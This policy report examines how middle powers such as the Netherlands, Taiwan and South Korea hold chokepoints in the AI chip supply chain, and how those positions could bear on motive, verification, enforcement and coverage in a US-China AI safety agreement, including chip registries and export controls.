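# How Middle Powers' Positions in the AI Supply Chain Could Change, and What That Would Mean for AI Safety Agreements

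## The AI supply chain and what a safety agreement would need

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) depends on chips, the machines that make them, data centres and electricity. Companies in the United States and China train the most capable models, known as frontier AI, but neither country makes everything this training requires. The Netherlands builds the machines that print the finest circuits, and Taiwan manufactures the chips. South Korea supplies most of the fast memory used with them, and Japan supplies many of the materials and tools. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) offers energy, sites and capital for data centres. Some of these countries would be very hard to replace, so their governments may have some say in how AI develops, and perhaps in whether the United States and China agree to limit its dangers.

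How much say they have depends on where the chain narrows, and on what an agreement between two rivals would have to contain.

### One chip, from design to data centre

The B300 is a processor that the American company Nvidia sells for training and running AI models. Nvidia's engineers lay out the circuits with specialised software, and the company then sends the design to a foundry, a company that makes chips for other firms. AMD, Google and Amazon do the same. For chips this advanced, the foundry is nearly always Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC).

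TSMC starts with a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, and coats it with a chemical that reacts to light. A lithography machine projects a pattern onto the coating, and other tools then etch the pattern into the wafer or lay new material on top. The cycle repeats for weeks to build up the chip's layers. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes machines that print with it. The previous generation of machines, which uses deep ultraviolet light (DUV), prints many of the other layers. Japanese companies supply many of the light-sensitive chemicals and much of the other equipment.

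The resulting piece of silicon, the logic die, does the arithmetic, but it would sit idle most of the time without high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed it data quickly. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make HBM. TSMC then places the die and the stacks side by side on a thin silicon wiring layer, a step called advanced packaging. TSMC calls its version for AI chips CoWoS. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections between memory and logic (*Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, 2026).

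The chip then joins thousands of others in a data centre, where they provide compute, the processing power that trains and runs models. The data centre needs a grid connection, which can take years to get, and someone has to pay for all of it long before it brings in revenue.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, an economics paper from the State University of New York, put most of these steps on one scale, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which competition authorities use to judge mergers. The index squares each supplier's market share in percent and adds up the squares:

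HHI = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

A market with one supplier scores 100², or 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by a market's score gives the number of equally large firms that would produce that score. US agencies call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800, which is equivalent to between five and six equally large firms. The table gives Akimitsu's score where one exists.

| Step | What happens | Who leads | Concentration |
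|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Engineers lay out the circuits | United States (Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon) | Four firms take most of the world's AI memory and packaging |
| Lithography | A machine prints circuit patterns with light | Netherlands (ASML) | 10,000 for the most advanced machines |
| Fabrication | A foundry builds the chip layer by layer | Taiwan (TSMC) | TSMC holds the vast majority of the most advanced capacity |
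| Memory | Memory makers stack chips into HBM | South Korea (SK Hynix, Samsung), then the United States (Micron) | 4,174 |
| Packaging | A packager joins processor and memory | Taiwan (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| Data centre | Operators link thousands of chips into clusters | United States (the large cloud companies) | 1,410 |
| Electricity | Power stations and grids supply the site | No single leader | Low worldwide, but each site depends on its local grid |
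| Finance | Companies, lenders and state funds pay in advance | United States, with growing Gulf money | Many sources |

The packaging score is the square of TSMC's share, which is about 90 percent. HBM's score of 4,174 is the score a market split equally among 2.4 firms would have. Use of frontier models has the lowest score, about 1,150, because a dozen providers share the market. But that score is based on whose models people use, and many companies that sell a decent model could not train one at the frontier.

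China has the advantage upstream of the chips. Akimitsu's index is near 9,800 for the production of gallium, a metal that chipmakers use, and 8,100 for the processing of rare earths. Ore deposits are much less concentrated than refining, so Akimitsu concludes that other countries could end their dependence by building their own refining capacity. Until they do, China can also withhold materials that the rest of the chain needs.

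Economists have long warned against inferring market power directly from a concentration index, since the result depends on how the market is defined. Akimitsu replies that each of these steps is a single stage that buyers cannot avoid. This is convincing for EUV machines but less obvious for memory, where an unhappy customer can in principle switch to one of two other makers. In practice, the customer can switch only if those makers have supply left to sell.

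### Where the shortage sits

Since 2025 they have had very little. Epoch AI estimated the components that the four large American designers used in each quarter of 2024 and 2025 by multiplying the number of chips of each type they produced by the parts each type needs, allowing for faulty units. It then compared the result with estimates of world supply. The four spent about $22 billion on components in 2024 and $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounts for around $20 billion of the increase.

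Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52 percent of AI chip component cost at the start of 2024 to 63 percent by the last quarter of 2025. Packaging fell from 19 to 15 percent over the same period, and the logic die, which does the computing, stayed near 13 or 14 percent. These estimates have wide margins. If only the price of memory is uncertain, memory's share was 48 to 56 percent in early 2024 and 60 to 67 percent in late 2025, so the rise looks real. If every price estimate is off at once in the direction that most weakens the trend, the two ranges overlap. The figures cover only the chip, not networking, cooling, buildings or power, and Epoch AI does not yet track Huawei or other Chinese designers.

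The four designers took 80 to 85 percent of the world's CoWoS packaging by the end of 2025 and nearly all HBM in the second half of that year, but only about 11 percent of leading-edge logic wafers. Their share of wafers is smaller because the production lines that make AI processors also make chips for phones, laptops and networking gear. An AI company that wants more wafers can therefore outbid a phone maker. HBM and CoWoS have almost no customers outside AI, so there is little supply to win from other industries, and extra supply has to wait for new plants.

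Packaging ran short first. From late 2024 into early 2025, the four designers used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS capacity. TSMC added capacity through 2025, and the shortage eased.

Memory took its place, partly because of export controls, which are rules that require a licence for goods to leave a country or reach certain buyers. Chinese companies anticipated new American controls and stocked up. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped them 7 million HBM stacks, worth about $1.4 billion, in December 2024 alone. The controls then closed the Chinese market. That alone should have left more memory for other buyers, but American demand grew faster than the Chinese market had shrunk, partly because each new chip carries much more memory. Nvidia's B300 holds 288 gigabytes, compared with 141 on its earlier H200. All three HBM makers are now effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to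 last through 2027. Large customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines, including the EUV machines to equip them.

In about a year, the scarcest input went from one made by a Taiwanese company to one made mainly by South Korean companies, and neither government had chosen this. This may well change again. Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, uses a newer TSMC process, and Epoch AI expects advanced logic to become a more serious constraint over the next few years. A country's place in the chain depends partly on product design choices by engineers in California.

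Lithography does not appear in these figures, although nobody could make the logic dies without it. Whether an input is scarce this year is a separate question from whether it can be replaced. Neither scarcity nor irreplaceability is enough by itself to give a government leverage, meaning the ability to change another state's decision by withholding something it needs or attaching conditions to it.

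### What counts as a middle power

Countries in this position are usually called "middle powers", though scholars disagree about what the term means. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, describe definitions based on military and economic weight, regional influence, conduct in international bodies, and what countries call themselves. Writers on AI have tended to mean the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues object that this leaves out countries such as Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the most demanding rules for AI providers. They instead define middle powers as countries that host no frontier developer but still have some influence over how companies use AI, as large markets, regional examples or rule-makers.

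The think-tank Chatham House argues that chipmaking, affordable energy or leadership in regulation can raise a country's standing in AI beyond what its economy, army and diplomacy would suggest. Following that view, a middle power in this report is a state other than the United States and China that has influence in AI through its economy, technology, energy or capital. Taiwan counts as one because its authorities control what leaves its factories, even though most governments do not recognise it as a state.

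The choice of definition affects which tools we consider. Under a definition based on rule-making, governments have done little that is binding so far. Schwab and colleagues reviewed the AI rules of twenty jurisdictions and found that only 22 percent of the relevant provisions are in binding law. Outside the European Union, none of the twenty legally requires developers to have their models evaluated. These governments are trying to regulate models that foreign companies have already built, whereas a country that supplies chips or chipmaking machines is involved before a model exists.

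### Four tests for an agreement

In this report, coordinated AI safety governance means agreed limits or safeguards on frontier AI that bind developers in both the United States and China. This excludes company pledges, export controls that one side imposes on the other, and non-binding statements of principle. Whether such an agreement could be reached and last depends on motive, checking, enforcement and coverage. A change in any supplier's position can help with some of these and hurt others.

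Motive is a matter of whether Washington and Beijing each gain more from limits than from racing. A little notation shows what the answer turns on. Let A be the value to one government if both sides keep the limits, B if both race, C if it keeps the limits while its rival races, and D if it races while its rival holds back. Suppose it believes that the rival will comply with probability p. Keeping the limits is then the better choice when

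pA + (1 − p)C > pD + (1 − p)B.

Being the only one to hold back is presumably worse than racing together, so B is larger than C. If A is also larger than D, the condition becomes

p > (B − C) / [(A − D) + (B − C)].

Each side then needs only a certain amount of confidence in the other. If D is larger than A, meaning that racing ahead of a restrained rival is better for a side than mutual restraint, no amount of confidence is enough.

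Much of the public argument is about D. People who think the winner of an AI race gains a lasting advantage will put D very high, while those who think the winner would probably lose control of what it had built will put D close to disaster, whoever wins. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leans towards the first view. In *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, he calls the American technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues from the second view in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so in Lifland's view an international deal is probably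 necessary.

Verification means checking that each side complies, and its difficulty depends on what the agreement limits. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed perplexity as a shared yardstick (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options, so a lower number means a better predictor. One weakness for an agreement between rivals is that an inspector needs the model to measure its perplexity, and a developer with a secret, stronger model would not hand it over. Hardware is harder to hide because chips come from a few factories and a large cluster draws a lot of power.

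Enforcement depends on whether anyone can penalise breaking the limits or staying out of the agreement. In the notation above, a penalty lowers D. The obvious penalty is withholding chips, and the United States already does a good deal of this. Bessent said in November 2026 that the H200, which he described as Nvidia's second tier, was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence. That week the Commerce Department tightened its rules again, extending them to overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Washington has also drawn several suppliers into Pax Silica, a US-led partnership on the AI supply chain.

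These controls hardly amount to the enforcement an agreement needs. They exist to protect a lead and would stay in place whether or not Beijing accepted limits on frontier AI, so they give it no reason to accept such limits. They would start to work as enforcement if Washington offered to loosen them in return for compliance. They also make compliance harder to check, because China is responding by building its own supply of chips, and foreign suppliers cannot count the chips that Chinese factories make.

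Coverage means that the agreement reaches every place able to train frontier models. Few places can do so now. As of July 2026, Schwab and colleagues placed no developer from their twenty jurisdictions above 10²⁶ computing operations in training, a threshold from Californian law. Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada came closest. But companies can use computers outside their home country, so an agreement that covered only American and Chinese territory would miss a cluster that an American or Chinese company rented in the Gulf. If a third country began to train frontier models outside the limits, mutual restraint would be less valuable to Washington and Beijing, and their motive for an agreement would weaken.

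### Where coordination stands in December 2026

No agreement in force in early December 2026 meets the definition, but there has been a rush of proposals, some from the companies that an agreement would restrain.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay on slowing AI development. He disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve the company's security and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it does what people intend. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. The essay also proposes five principles for legislation, which Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*: mandatory risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside the companies with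 employee-level access, a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole.

On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published their own text, *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the companies would agree on the limits together and would have to show adequate safeguards before each increase in capability.

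It is unusual for two competitors to ask for restraint on the same day, and this makes it harder for Washington to call limits an imposition on its industry. But the proposals are far from an international agreement, and neither would bind a Chinese developer. Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so a purely American slowdown has little room. A six-week delay would use up roughly an eighth to a quarter of such a lead. Lifland calls the essay a step in the right direction but complains that it hardly mentions international coordination and seems to assume that a domestic slowdown could be enough.

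The British government has the most developed proposal for an agreement between states. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20, which includes both the United States and China, to adopt a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four guardrails. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it goes wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should have good reason to be confident that AI does good and stays out of the hands of bad actors. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, is to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December.

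The urgency reflects the institute's own assessment, which told Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). The compact's design is strongest on checking, because it calls for outside experts and incident reports. The G20 would also give it good coverage, but its guardrails include no penalty for countries that ignore them. The larger obstacle is that the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026).

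Washington has been more willing to talk to Beijing directly. During Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2026, the two governments set up a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for artificial intelligence, and agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House did not say what would count as an incident, so either side could decide that it has nothing to report. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, welcomed the dialogue but said that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

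In November, before the leaders met again, Bessent widened the agenda a little by saying in New York that the two countries expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If the exchange happens, it could matter a good deal, because inspectors on both sides would need some common idea of what a dangerous model looks like, but it would not oblige any company to do anything.

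Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent, they agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved, however capable the AI. That commitment covers the use of AI in war and does not restrict the development of frontier models. Trump opposed global AI regulation, while Xi urged safety coordination between the two countries, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Their next meeting, the fourth of the year, is due in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Reuters listed import duties and the fate of a tariff truce as the unfinished business for that meeting.

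## When control of a scarce input gives a state leverage

ASML, the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, needs the Dutch government's permission to export them. In principle, this lets the Netherlands stop any other country from building a leading-edge chip factory. But the Dutch have spent several years restricting sales to China largely because the United States wanted them to, which suggests that control of a scarce input can give a state less leverage than it appears to.

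### Networks and hubs

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman developed the best-known theory of this kind of power. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman 2019) describes the world economy as a set of networks in which a few hubs have far more connections than the rest. Hubs grow for ordinary business reasons. A payment service with many members is more useful to the next bank that joins, and firms at the centre of a network learn more than firms at its edge. But every hub is in some country's territory, and that country's government can turn it against others. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner 2020) defines weaponized interdependence as using a position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage.

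Farrell and Newman distinguish two ways a state can use its control of a hub. It can cut others off, which they call the chokepoint effect, or collect the information that passes through, which they call the panopticon effect. In a conversation published as *Henry Farrell and Abe Newman on Weaponized Interdependence* (Krugman 2026), Farrell traced the idea to their research on SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for transfers. Together with its allies, the United States could both obtain SWIFT's data and shut countries out of it. With the internet, Washington could gather information from American companies, but it had no domestic institutions for cutting other countries off. So besides the hub itself, a state needs legal authority over it and officials able to use that authority.

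Control over chip supply can let a state both deny access to equipment and learn how it is used. The Dutch government can refuse an export licence, and ASML's engineers work beside the machines in its customers' factories. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) addresses a commenter's fear that Chinese foundries would resell equipment to military producers. It replies, in part, that exporters typically have staff on site.

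Farrell and Newman argue that network hubs are very hard to displace in the short to medium term. They were responding to an older view, which they associate with Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, that dependence usually runs both ways and that lopsided networks even out as new connections form. A chokepoint is a step in the supply chain with very few suppliers, no ready substitute and high barriers to entry. Both views matter to a government thinking of using one, because it has to get what it wants before the other side finds a replacement.

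### Three conditions

In *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan argues that a middle power needs to meet three conditions to use a scarce input as leverage successfully. The leading power must be unable to replace the input easily. Cutting off the supply must hurt the leading power more than the middle power. The middle power must also be able to withstand escalation, at least for a while.

Dylan states these conditions in words, but they also fit on one line. Suppose the holder stops supplying the input at time 0. It has leverage at a later time t if

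L(t) > C(t) and C(t) + R(t) < W, with t < S.

- S is the time the other side needs to find or build a substitute.
- L(t) is everything the other side has lost by time t because it lacks the input.
- C(t) is what the halt itself has cost the holder by then, mostly in lost sales.
- R(t) is the harm that the other side's retaliation has done to the holder.
- W is the most harm the holder will accept before it backs down.

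The holder may never have to stop supply, because a threat works if the other side believes that these inequalities would hold.

On the first condition, Akimitsu adds that the danger is losing the input altogether. Most upstream inputs are such a small part of the final product's cost that even a steep price rise hardly changes that cost, so a holder that only charged more would have little leverage. This is true of gallium, but much less so of memory, the most expensive part of an AI chip.

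The second condition is harder to apply than it sounds, because the same dollar loss matters far more to the Netherlands than to the United States. W partly corrects for this because it depends on how much loss the holder's economy and voters can tolerate. For the third condition, the other side can escalate within the supply chain, for instance by withholding parts, or in another area, such as finance or military protection.

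The three conditions leave out the size of the demand. If K is what the other side would give up by complying, it has a reason to comply only when L(t) exceeds K. A supplier would need a very large L(t) to get Washington to abandon a policy it cared about, but a small L(t) might be enough to get something that much of Washington already wanted.

### The talks between Washington and The Hague

In November 2022 the Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, said that the United States could not simply impose export controls on her country, "because the Americans need us too". To test that claim, Dylan interviewed senior former officials from both governments about the negotiations that followed. These concerned DUV immersion machines, the most capable lithography tools after EUV machines. The Netherlands was already keeping EUV machines out of China.

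Dylan chose the case because ASML is about as strong a chokepoint as any middle power has. If it gave the Dutch no leverage, weaker suppliers should expect little.

The controls are based on "overlay", a measure of how accurately a machine places one circuit pattern on top of the last. A lower figure means a more precise machine.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Washington restricts 11 types of American chipmaking equipment |
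| January 2023 | President Biden raises DUV machines with Prime Minister Mark Rutte, and the governments reach an unpublished deal |
| June 2023 | The Netherlands requires licences for DUV machines with an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or less |
| September 2023 | The Hague licenses ASML to keep shipping to China until January 2024 |
| October 2023 | Washington extends its own rules to Dutch machines with an overlay above 1.50 and up to 2.4 nanometres, if they are for advanced chipmaking |
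| January 2024 | The Hague revokes some of ASML's licences |
| September 2024 | The Netherlands adopts the 2.4-nanometre limit itself |
| December 2024 | Washington adds new rules on foreign-made chipmaking equipment |

Dylan's interviews support the view that the Dutch would not have acted when they did without American pressure. They had a lot to lose, because China bought 45 percent of ASML's DUV immersion machines in 2023 and 70 percent in 2024.

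The Dutch arguably got something in return. Washington restricted its own companies first, which hurt the toolmaker Lam Research most, and Under Secretary of Commerce Alan Estevez publicly called this a "down payment". The American restrictions also addressed a Dutch complaint that American etching and deposition tools were helping Chinese firms make up for their lack of EUV. The Dutch controls then took months to arrive, and the September licences let ASML ship even more. ASML reportedly delivered 21 DUV machines to China in October 2023 and 16 in November. China's share of ASML's total sales rose from 14 percent in 2022 to 29 percent in 2023. Even the American rule of October 2023 helped the Dutch government, which could tell Beijing that it had no choice.

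Dylan finds most of this less impressive on inspection. Washington would not have restricted its own companies unless it expected the controls to slow Chinese chipmaking. The two governments had agreed the timetable in advance, so the delay was planned. The licences did not last long once American officials learned of them, and in November 2023 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo confronted ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink. Rutte reportedly reprimanded Wennink that month. The volume of sales had surprised the Dutch government too, and it was poorly placed to bargain with exports whose scale it did not know.

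The most telling evidence is how officials explained Washington's delay in claiming legal authority over the machines. It could have done so from the start through the foreign direct product rule, which one former official called a "pistol on the table". When Dylan asked why it had waited, officials most often cited Biden's commitment to alliances, and several now wished they had moved faster. Some had worried that foreign companies would remove American parts from their products. No former US official cited fear of Dutch retaliation.

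### How American law reaches a Dutch machine

American export law applies to many goods that have never been in the United States. One route is the "de minimis" rule, which normally covers a foreign product only if it contains more than a small share of controlled American content. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that writes these rules, cut that share to zero for the less precise DUV machines, so a single controlled American part was enough to bring a machine under US law.

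The foreign direct product rule looks past a product's contents to the technology and tools behind it. It is really a family of rules, each for particular goods and buyers. The version for chipmaking equipment dates from December 2024 and appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). For a lithography machine, it works like this:

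1. The exporter checks whether the machine is a listed type. Advanced DUV machines are.
2. It then checks for a link to American technology. There is a link if the machine is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is. There is also a link if the machine contains a part, such as a chip, from a plant of that kind.
3. It checks the destination. The rule covers Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, which include China.
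4. It looks for an exemption. Exporters in a list of partner countries need no American licence, and neither do those in countries with equivalent controls, unless their parent company has its headquarters in Macau or an embargoed country.
5. Without an exemption, the exporter must apply for an American licence, even if neither it nor the machine has ever been in the United States.

The part of the second step that covers chips applies very widely. American tools are so common in chip factories that, in a companion rule for blacklisted companies, the Bureau of Industry and Security tells exporters to presume that any chip was made with at least one. Because a modern lithography machine contains many chips, ASML could replace all its American suppliers and its machines could still fall under US jurisdiction because of a controller chip from Taiwan.

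Replacing those suppliers would be hard, and ASML also depends on its own operations in the United States. Its subsidiary Cymer makes the EUV light source in San Diego, and another subsidiary in San Jose develops the tools that find defects in wafers. ASML's largest research site outside Europe is in Connecticut, and the company builds EUV machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy. If the Dutch withheld machines from American customers, Washington could cut off these parts and leave ASML with little to sell to anyone. Dylan calls this "mutually assured destruction at best". In the notation above, R(t) could reach W long before the American chip industry suffered much.

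The exemptions give Washington a less visible way to apply pressure. When the Dutch matched the American limits in September 2024, the United States stopped applying its own rules to those exports. The Dutch government therefore regained control of its licensing by adopting American policy. Japan has a similar exemption, which, according to the Japanese company TIMEWELL (2026), covers the rules on chipmaking equipment but not the rule on advanced computing.

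American leverage also has a time limit. Many companies that commented on the 2022 controls warned that foreign competitors would "design out" American parts. The same worry came up in Dylan's interviews and is probably the closest thing to Dutch leverage in the record. Some in Washington feared that European firms would need fewer American parts in ten years, but nobody there feared that the Dutch government would soon cut off supplies.

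### How far one case goes

Dylan interviewed a small number of people, who were recalling a single negotiation in which they had taken part. Former American officials may prefer to remember sparing an ally out of principle rather than caution. A risk can also shape a decision without anyone mentioning it later, perhaps because everyone ruled out the option that would have created it. Still, the interviews show that fear of retaliation was not prominent in the minds of the people who made the choice, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that ASML protected the Dutch.

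The case also shows only how the Dutch tried to resist an American demand to restrict trade with a third country. Nobody tested whether they could have won something from Washington on another subject, or from Beijing. American restraint also depended on an administration that valued alliances for their own sake, and a different one might have used its coercive power immediately.

ASML is the strongest case only on the first condition. It is rather weak on the third, because it relies on American technology and the Netherlands relies on American military protection. China shows that the ability to withstand retaliation matters more here than how hard a product is to replace. In a June 2025 speech, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that China had "cornered the market" for rare earths and put the United States in a "crunch". Farrell, in *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, reads the speech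 as a hint at the administration's reasoning. Farrell and Newman, in *The Weaponized World Economy*, conclude that Washington must now defend itself against other countries' chokepoints. China's control of rare earth refining is no stronger than ASML's control of EUV lithography, but China has a huge home market and does not depend on American protection.

### How long a halt takes to work

Even a state that can withstand retaliation has to hold out until the loss of the input affects the other side, and how long that takes depends heavily on where in the supply chain the halt occurs. The durations in the following illustrative example are round assumptions, not measurements.

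Suppose a country has 100 units of AI compute running and adds 5 units a month. A new lithography machine takes 12 months to install and adjust before it starts on commercial wafers. Processing a wafer takes four months, packaging and testing, when the memory is added, take two, and getting the finished chip into a working data centre takes another two. A batch of new lithography machines is due just as the halt begins, and would raise the monthly addition to 6 units from month 21.

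The only stockpile is the foundry's three-month supply of spare parts. If the machine maker withdraws its engineers and stops sending parts, the foundry can maintain production until that supply runs out. After that, the number of wafers it starts falls each month by a tenth of the original level, and the new machines stand idle.

| What stops at month 0 | Months before new compute is affected | Compute running after 12 months | Compute running after 24 months |
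|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 160 | 224 |
| New lithography machines | 20 | 160 | 220 |
| Servicing of existing machines | 11 | 159.5 | 177.5 |
| Memory | 4 | 120 | 120 |
| Finished chips | 2 | 110 | 110 |

Stopping exports of finished chips almost immediately cuts off growth in a country's computing power. Stopping exports of new lithography machines has no effect for 20 months, and after that the country loses only the added production, because its old machines keep working. Stopping servicing takes most of a year to have an effect, but it then disrupts existing factories.

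In every row, the original 100 units keep running. A halt anywhere in the chain slows the growth of computing power but doesn't shut down existing chips, though some will fail or wear out over the following years. A developer with a large cluster could keep training models on it during the halt.

If new machines were halted, ASML would start losing sales in the first month and the Dutch might face retaliation in the first week, but the customer's data centres would be unaffected for nearly two years. A rival supplier that needed 18 months to start production would therefore enter the market before the halt had reduced the customer's compute. Nobody could replace EUV that fast, but this is a serious concern for DUV machines, which Nikon also makes. Investors and governments would react well before the data centres were affected, because a chipmaker would know immediately that its next factory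 was in trouble. The threat of a halt may therefore give the Dutch more leverage than the halt itself.

### When every state wants a chokepoint

Using a chokepoint also weakens it. The Substack writer guywj, in *The Limits of Leverage*, compares it to a bee's sting, which works once. Each new American chip control gives China another reason to develop its own chip industry faster.

In *The chokepoint view has a massive blind spot*, Farrell (2026) summarises a *Foreign Affairs* article written with Newman and Yeling Tan. They criticise policymakers for counting their own sources of leverage while neglecting what happens when many countries build them at once. Farrell describes the result as an "economic security dilemma", by analogy with an arms race. One country secures a chokepoint to protect itself, others feel threatened and look for their own, and all of them end up less secure. Beijing,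 for example, might respond to the MATCH Act, a bill in Congress to stop sales of DUV machines to China, by withholding rare earths.

Governments that expect every dependence to become a weapon will also have less of the mutual confidence that an AI safety agreement needs.

The argument gives a single government little guidance, though, because restraint by one country does not end the dilemma and may leave that country exposed. The Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation founded by the former British prime minister, has a more practical method for deciding which dependencies deserve attention. Sim, Smith and Kakkad (2026), in *Technological Chokepoints*, tell governments to assess one specific technology at a time on three measures, in a fixed order:

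- Exposure covers how many substitutes exist, how long replacement would take, how concentrated the suppliers are and what switching would cost.
- Strategic importance covers military uses, the political alignment of the suppliers, how many sectors would suffer and how much future innovation depends on the technology.
- Feasibility covers whether the country could build the technology itself, buy it from allies, influence the market or bargain with a strength elsewhere.

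Analysts score each of these twelve points from 1 to 5 against set descriptions. For replacement time, 1 means weeks and 4 means one to three years. They choose the lower score when in doubt, justify each score in a sentence or two, and say how confident they are. They score feasibility last so that knowing a convenient policy exists does not influence their judgement of how serious the problem is.

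Sim and colleagues then use the pattern of scores to choose a policy. Britain's reliance on American cloud companies, for example, scores high on exposure and importance, but Britain can do little about it. Amazon and Microsoft take 70 to 80 percent of cloud revenue there, and fewer than 1 percent of customers switch provider each year. Sim and colleagues therefore advise "managed dependence", which means protecting the most sensitive uses and giving up on a national rival. Where a government has practical tools, as Singapore has in adapting open AI models, they recommend targeted intervention. If exposure is high but the technology is not very important, they suggest leaving it to the market.

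For a country that holds a chokepoint, they reverse the method and score how exposed everyone else is. ASML is a textbook case, but they still advise the Dutch to keep this leverage in reserve as a deterrent and to hold it within a coalition of allies. The scores thoroughly check Dylan's first condition but help much less with the third. A government that relied on them alone would overrate its position, because the danger of American retaliation appears in the discussion of ASML but not in its scoring.

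Middle powers that supply scarce inputs might withstand more pressure together than any one of them could. guywj made this argument in *The Future's Not Set* after Washington restricted foreign access to Anthropic's model Fable, and proposed that middle powers pool their chokepoints. guywj concedes that the United States might still split the group by dealing with its members one at a time.

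## How suppliers could help make and enforce an AI safety agreement

In guywj's scenario, supplier states pool their chokepoints to press governments that do not want limits on AI. These states may have more to offer once Washington and Beijing accept limits, or are considering them. Neither government would trust the other to comply, and many of the factories, machines and data centres they would want to check are in third countries.

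Two published designs for an agreement rely on suppliers' help. One is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a complete draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. It also requires monitoring of every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

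Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a narrower "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members of that treaty may not export nuclear material to states that fail the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Under Belfield's agreement, members would not be allowed to export the most advanced AI chips to states that fail safeguards set by a new international AI agency.

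| Job for a supplier | Draft treaty | Secure Chips Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Inspectors follow each new chip from the memory and logic plants to a declared data centre | A registry of chip identities, then custody records and random audits |
| Conditional supply | Members can buy chips by default and outsiders cannot | Only states that meet the safeguards can import large quantities |
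| Hardware features | Workload checks and remote shut-off, once these are secure enough | Location checks, networking limits and remote switch-off |
| Hosting | Declared sites open to inspectors, with an option to place AI infrastructure in third countries | Members withhold chips from unregulated "compute havens" |
| Brokerage | American and Chinese inspectors do most of the checking themselves | The agency acts as a third-party auditor |

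Supplier states would have little say under the draft treaty. Its governing council starts with two members, the United States and China, and may later add states with particular leverage over AI. Sales of AI chipmaking equipment need the council's consensus even between treaty members, so China could veto the sale of an ASML machine to a factory in Taiwan or Arizona. The council could also cap the world's production of AI chips, and the treaty would restrict research into better ways of making them. A supplier's main reward for joining is that only members may make or own AI chips.

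### Counting chips at the source

A chip registry lists who owns each chip and where it is. It starts with factory records of how many wafers a plant processed, how many working chips came out, their serial numbers, and who took delivery. Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that this is practical because fewer than 20 plants make the relevant chips, and they think governments could set up an ownership registry in under a year. Each firm in the supply chain would record every transfer, and inspectors would visit the plants to confirm that output matches the records.

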